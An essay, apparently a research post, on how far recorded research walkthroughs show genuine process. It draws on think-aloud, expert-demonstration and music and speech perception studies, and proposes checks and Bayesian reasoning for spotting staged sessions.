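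People report more about their thinking when they watch a replay of their work than when they rely on memory alone. In *Uncovering the problem-solving process* (Van Gog, Paas and colleagues, 2005), 26 people looked for faults in simulated electrical circuits. They either thought aloud, recalled their thinking afterward, or commented on a replay that showed their eye movements, mouse movements and typing. Compared with plain recall, both thinking aloud and the replay led people to report more about what they did and how. Only thinking aloud led them to report more about why they did it, and only the replay led them to report more about how they monitored their own thinking, such as noticing that they were confused. A researcher should therefore give her reasons during the session and use the replay to add what she was unsure about. In *Uncovering video-based learning processes* (2026), 26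 students who were learning from videos also reported most when they watched a replay with their own gaze marked on it. Both experiments measured how much people reported, not whether it was true.

Replays are especially useful when the expert can't narrate while working. For *Getting Inside the Expert's Head*, White, Braund and colleagues (2018) used eye-tracking glasses to record four doctors leading the treatment of ten badly injured patients. Within a week of each case, the doctor watched the video and talked through it for 30 to 45 minutes. For example, the doctors described how they anticipated problems and which information they ignored. All four said the method had uncovered thinking they had been unaware of. They may be right, but Maier's participants were also sure of their explanations, and nobody could check the doctors' memories against what they had thought at the time.

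*The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy* (Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues, 2011) tested whether the recovered knowledge helps learners. The researchers interviewed six surgeons about the same airway operation, merged their answers into a lesson, and randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to this lesson or the usual one. The group with the new lesson averaged 17.75 on a 19-point checklist, against 15.14 for the other group. The groups did not differ significantly on a written test. The comparison is biased towards the new lesson because the interviews produced both the checklist and the aid that its students practised with. Different people also taught the two groups. The result is still encouraging for anyone who wants lessons to include decisions that experts leave out.

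Surgeons have combined recordings with interviews. *Developing Cognitive Task Analysis–based Educational Videos for Basic Surgical Skills* describes teaching videos for which three plastic surgeons performed each skill while describing it and then answered probing questions. An alignment researcher could do something similar within a day or two of an exploratory session. A colleague, or a language model with the transcript, could pick about ten decisions she made without giving a reason. She would rewatch each one, stopping before the result appeared, and answer the questions in the table. If she published her answers as a separate track, viewers could distinguish what she said during the session from what she added after she knew how it ended.

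Some of her answers would still be guesses, but she could test a few of them. If she says that a spike in one plot made her suspect a bug, a colleague could later mix similar plots, with and without the spike, into her ordinary work and see which ones she investigates. If she investigates both kinds equally often, the spike probably didn't make her suspicious.

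## How to tell genuine process from a staged performance

Even if a researcher reports her thoughts accurately, the session may not be typical of her work. She may have chosen an easy problem, worked out the answer beforehand, behaved differently because people would watch, edited the recording, or published it only because it went well. Each of these misleads viewers, but most are harmless if she mentions them.

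### Five departures from ordinary work

Nanda was open about choosing a small problem that would record well. An easy problem makes research look quicker and more successful than it usually is, but viewers who know about the choice can allow for it.

Preparation is deceptive only if the presenter pretends not to know what is coming. It can also be hard to say what counts as preparation. Nanda told The Inside View that his first read-along was "incredibly low prep", but he had helped write the paper.

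An audience can lead a researcher to check her work more or give up sooner. She may not notice the change, so she may not be able to disclose it fully.

Cutting a two-hour wait for a model to train saves viewers time without misleading them, but cutting two hours that the researcher spent on a wrong hypothesis misrepresents how the research went. A short list of the cuts, with the length of each and the reason for it, would let viewers judge whether the editing was misleading.

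A collection of honest recordings can still mislead if researchers publish only the sessions that went well. Nanda admitted to mild selection of this kind for his first session. He had released only seven of his 23 recorded hours by September 2023, but said he hadn't got round to releasing the rest.

Suppose half of those 23 hours had gone badly. Seven hours picked at random would include about three and a half bad ones, while the best seven would include none. His explanation suggests the choice was closer to random. But people may take longer to post sessions that bored or embarrassed them, so the public recordings can't show how often his sessions fail.

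### What experts change when they demonstrate

In *How Experts Adapt Their Gaze Behavior When Modeling a Task to Novices*, Emhardt, Kok and colleagues (2020) measured how much professional programmers change their behavior when they switch from working to teaching. Each of the 22 programmers debugged at least one Python program while thinking aloud, and most did two. The programs were about 40 lines long and contained four bugs each. After each program, the programmer recorded a video showing an imaginary student with very little experience how to fix the same bugs. Eighteen university students who had just taken an introductory course also tried the programs. An eye tracker recorded where everyone looked.

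| Average per program | Students working | Experts working | Experts demonstrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 19.1 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| Times they ran the code | 23.1 | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| Glances between code and output per run | 6.5 | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| Milliseconds the eyes rested on one spot | 484 | 293 | 312 |

When demonstrating, the experts looked slightly longer at each spot and switched between the code and its output more often than when they were working, which made them more like the students. But they ran the code only about half as often, which made them even less like the students. Emhardt and colleagues suggest that experts slow down processes that have become automatic and exaggerate the strategies they think are worth teaching, such as understanding the code before testing it.

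The number of runs also varied less between demonstrations, with the standard deviation falling from 7.0 to 2.1. Someone who watched several might conclude that an expert needs about six runs to fix a program like this, when some of the same experts had needed far more.

The experts had already solved each program before they demonstrated it, so they may have run the code less often because they knew the answer rather than because they were teaching. Emhardt and colleagues propose a control group that does the task twice without teaching anyone. Until somebody runs that experiment, the figures measure the combined effect of rehearsal and an audience, which is still a fair guide to a rehearsed walkthrough.

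Researchers who make teaching videos often stage them. *Eye tracking in Educational Science* describes a procedure in which the expert sees the task before recording starts and afterwards checks the recording against questions such as whether a student will know what each term means. The stated reason is that experts differ so much from beginners that trying to make beginners act like them is pointless.

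Many programming teachers plant bugs. A teaching assistant told Su and Wang that he prepares only an outline for simple tasks and approaches them as a student starting from scratch would. The most experienced lecturer in that study keeps a printed solution to help with unexpected mistakes. None of this is dishonest in a classroom, where everyone expects the teacher to know the answer, but it means a visible mistake doesn't prove that a session was unplanned.

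Planted bugs are probably easy to fix, so a bug that holds the presenter up for 15 minutes is better evidence of a genuine session than a typo they fix within seconds.

### Whether people can tell by watching

Nobody seems to have tested whether viewers can tell a genuine research session from a rehearsed one. The closest experiments are on music and speech.

Engel and Keller (2011), in *The perception of musical spontaneity in improvised and imitated jazz performances*, played 84 ten-second clips of piano melodies to 22 jazz musicians. Half were improvisations. In the other half, a pianist copied another pianist's improvisation from a written transcription, with as much practice and as many takes as they wanted. The musicians judged 55% of the clips correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 44% to 65%, and most of the musicians weren't confident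 in their answers. Those who had started jazz piano younger or who played it more in groups did somewhat better.

The improvised solos in the clips were less regular in timing and loudness than the rehearsed copies, perhaps because the improvisers were still deciding what to play next. *Practice makes too perfect*, which also compares improvised jazz solos with rehearsed copies, found that irregular keystroke force was a more consistent sign of improvisation than irregular timing. Engel and Keller's listeners tended to call the more irregular clips improvised, which was roughly the right approach, but they still got nearly half of the answers wrong.

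A re-enacted research session might be even harder to detect, because the researcher is copying herself. Engel and Keller mention that when pianists copied their own improvisations in familiar styles, their timing was not reliably more regular than in the originals.

In *Brain oscillation recordings of the audience in a live concert-like setting*, a live audience rated improvised versions of pieces by Bach and Melartin as more improvisatory than the regular versions. This was probably an easier comparison, because the audience didn't have to tell an improvisation from a careful copy of it.

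People can usually tell spontaneous speech from read speech. Blaauw (1995), in *On the Perceptual Classification of Spontaneous and Read Speech*, took fluent remarks from an interview and had the speaker read the same words from a transcript. Listeners who heard one remark at a time classified 79% correctly. They did about as well, at 77%, with five men explaining how to assemble a picture of a house from pieces of cardboard.

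In the interview, spontaneous speech was faster than reading and varied less in pitch, but in the cardboard instructions it was slower and varied more, so no single clue identified the readers. Blaauw concludes that reading aloud has a typical sound, and that listeners take any departure from it as a sign of spontaneity. A viewer who trusts slow, hesitant narration could therefore be misled.

Listeners in other studies could also tell spontaneous speech from read speech. *The recognition of read and spontaneous speech in local vernacular* (Dellwo, Leemann and Kolly, 2015) tested 26 listeners on Zurich German. The listeners scored 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, apparently by using very subtle clues. In *Calibrating the detection of spontaneous speech* (2013), speakers described maps and then read their own descriptions aloud at least a week later. Listeners could pick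 out the spontaneous version from a sentence or part of one, but not from a two-word phrase.

A transcript loses much of this information. Mehta and Cutler summarise a 1987 study by Johns-Lewis in which listeners were good at telling conversation from read or rehearsed speech, but people who saw only the written sentences were less accurate.

These results are less reassuring for walkthroughs than they look, because a presenter can rehearse the experiment and then talk about it without a script. Her sentences would be spontaneous and sound that way, even though she already knew every result.

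### Checks that go beyond the performance

Since intuition is a poor guide, viewers should look for evidence that would be inconvenient to fake.

An uncut recording rules out editing, especially if a clock stays on screen, but it doesn't show what the researcher did before pressing record. Rehearsing a three-hour take would be tedious, so length is weak evidence that the work wasn't rehearsed.

Run logs can reveal earlier work. Many researchers use software that records when each training run started, what settings it used and whether it crashed. If the log contains 30 runs on the same question from the day before, the researcher had prepared. If the first run in the log starts when viewers see her launch it, she probably hadn't, though she could have done earlier runs under another account.

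Commit timestamps are weaker evidence because Git, the usual tool for saving versions of code as commits, lets users set any date. The time a hosting site received the code is harder to change.

A Jupyter notebook also keeps a partial record, because the software numbers each cell of code in the order it runs. If a notebook's five cells are numbered 1, 2, 9, 5 and 14, the researcher ran cells at least 14 times, and at least nine of those runs no longer have a number because she reran or deleted the cell. Viewers can check whether the recording shows those runs. A notebook numbered from 1 to 5 is weak evidence either way, because careful researchers often restart a notebook and run it from top to bottom before publishing it.

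A researcher who announces her question in advance can't quietly swap it for one that worked out better. The announcement is useful only if she also promises to publish whatever happens, and it doesn't stop her from solving the problem before she announces it. A better method would be to publish a list of ten questions and have a viewer draw one at random as the session starts, because she would then have to rehearse all ten to be sure of staging the session.

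An unresolved ending is weak evidence that a recording shows genuine research. Demonstrations normally reach an answer, whereas Nanda's first session stopped before he had a full explanation of his model. But anyone can imitate this by stopping early. A researcher's whole collection is more informative, because if 20 recordings all end in success, she has probably left some out or chosen very easy problems.

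An error that someone else finds later, like the learning-rate mistake a viewer found in Nanda's published code, is better evidence of genuine process than one the presenter fixes on screen. A presenter who plants a bug wants viewers to see her fix it, so she has little reason to leave it in the code. An error found later still doesn't prove that the session was her first attempt, since she could have made the same mistake in rehearsal. Viewers can find such errors only if she shares the code.

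Most of these checks apply to a single recording, so they can't show whether a researcher published only the sessions that went well. For that, viewers need to know about every session. A researcher who can't publish them all, perhaps because some contain confidential information, could still number them and post one line on how each ended. She could leave failures off the list, but this is riskier if other people saw those sessions begin, as they could have on Nanda's open Zoom calls.

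### How much one bug should count

Viewers can calculate how far a clue should move their opinion. Suppose a viewer thinks a session is equally likely to be genuine or rehearsed, and suppose a bug that looks unplanned appears in 60% of genuine sessions and 20% of rehearsed ones. Among 100 sessions of each kind, 60 genuine and 20 rehearsed would contain such a bug. A viewer who sees one should therefore raise the probability that the session is genuine from 50% to 75% (60 out of 80), and a viewer who sees none should lower it to 33% (40 out of 120).

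The viewer multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 1 by 60/20 and gets 3 to 1. The starting odds matter as much as the bug. A viewer who initially thinks nine sessions in ten are genuine should be 96% sure that a session is genuine after seeing a bug, while a viewer who starts at one in ten should be 25% sure.

A bug loses its value as evidence of a genuine session once presenters know that viewers look for bugs, because they can plant more. In this table, 60% of genuine sessions still contain a bug.

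| Rehearsed sessions with a bug | Chance the session is genuine if there is a bug | Chance it is genuine if there is no bug |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | 33% |
| 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 43% | 67% |

In the last row, presenters have overdone it, and a bug makes the session look slightly suspicious.

A bug is also weaker evidence that a session is genuine if honest researchers discard their messiest sessions. If only 30% of the genuine sessions they publish contain a bug, seeing one raises the probability that a session is genuine from 50% to only 60%.

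Several bugs in one session shouldn't count as separate pieces of evidence that it was unstaged, because a presenter willing to plant one can easily plant three. Different kinds of evidence, such as a run log and a witness, add more to each other than several bugs do.

The same calculation applies to the listening experiments. Blaauw's listeners judged 81% of the spontaneous interview remarks to be spontaneous, but also 23% of the read ones, so a verdict of "spontaneous" would raise a 50% probability that a remark was spontaneous to about 78%. If the jazz musicians were equally accurate on both kinds of clip, a verdict of "improvised" would raise a 50% probability that a clip was improvised to only 55%.

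Giving even odds that an existing alignment recording is staged is probably too suspicious. There seems to be no known case of a faked one, and researchers currently have little to gain from faking them. For now, viewers have more reason to worry about which sessions they aren't seeing. Faking could become a bigger concern if employers or grantmakers started to judge applicants by their recordings.

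### What AI changes

AI models can now imitate a person's voice and face well enough that a video of a researcher talking no longer proves she said those things. A researcher could also fake a walkthrough without a generated video. She could ask an AI agent to solve the problem the day before, list a few plausible wrong turns and write a matching commit history, then perform the session herself. A convincing rehearsal that used to take days might now take an afternoon.

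Checks that involve other people, such as a hosting site's timestamps or a question that a viewer draws at random, should hold up better than checks that depend on files the presenter supplies, including run logs and notebook numbers. Viewers can also rerun the code. If they get the same plots, the results were real, although the researcher may have known them in advance.

A live audience could ask for a small, unexpected change to the experiment and have the researcher predict the result before running it. This would expose someone who had only memorised a script. It would be less likely to expose an expert who knew the problem well, and an agent could also suggest answers to the researcher off screen.

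Most researchers now work with an agent, so using one is not itself a sign of staging. But viewers need to know what the agent did before the recording began. A researcher could publish her earlier conversations with it about the problem, or say that there were none.

### Whether staging matters for learning

A prepared demonstration may be the better way to learn a technique. The presenter can leave out distractions, define terms and point to the right part of the screen at the right time. A planted mistake can also be instructive. Schoolchildren, for example, have learned from demonstrators who made errors and corrected them.

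It is uncertain whether preparation helps learners. *Effects of observing a model's natural or didactic problem solving*, a 2019 conference abstract, announced an experiment to compare natural and prepared videos for teaching debugging. It suggested that natural behaviour might be harder to follow but could show learners the standard they should eventually reach. Emhardt and colleagues added in a 2020 paper that a natural video might make learners explain more to themselves, and that those with less knowledge might need the prepared version. They noted that both kinds had helped learners in earlier studies, but that nobody had yet compared them.

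Staging does more harm when viewers are trying to learn how long research takes and how often it fails. In the debugging experiment, a student who took the demonstrations as normal would expect to finish in five and a half minutes, but the same experts had needed about seven and a half to find the bugs themselves. The gap could be much larger in research, because a rehearsed session can leave out days of failed attempts. A beginner who compares their own week with such a recording might decide they have no talent, or abandon a good project because it isn't moving as fast.

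Whether a walkthrough is staged also matters for learning to choose experiments. A presenter who already knows the answer can give good reasons for the experiment that worked, but viewers don't see her weigh it against others that looked equally promising at the time. If she includes a wrong turn, she already knows when to abandon it. Viewers may learn a sensible rule from this, but they get no practice in judging when to stop without knowing what comes next.

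Researchers could offer both versions, as Emhardt's programmers in effect did. They could record the real session, then spend half an hour demonstrating the solution to the same problem, and label each video. Viewers could learn the technique from the demonstration and use the session to see how long the work took and which failed attempts the demonstration left out.
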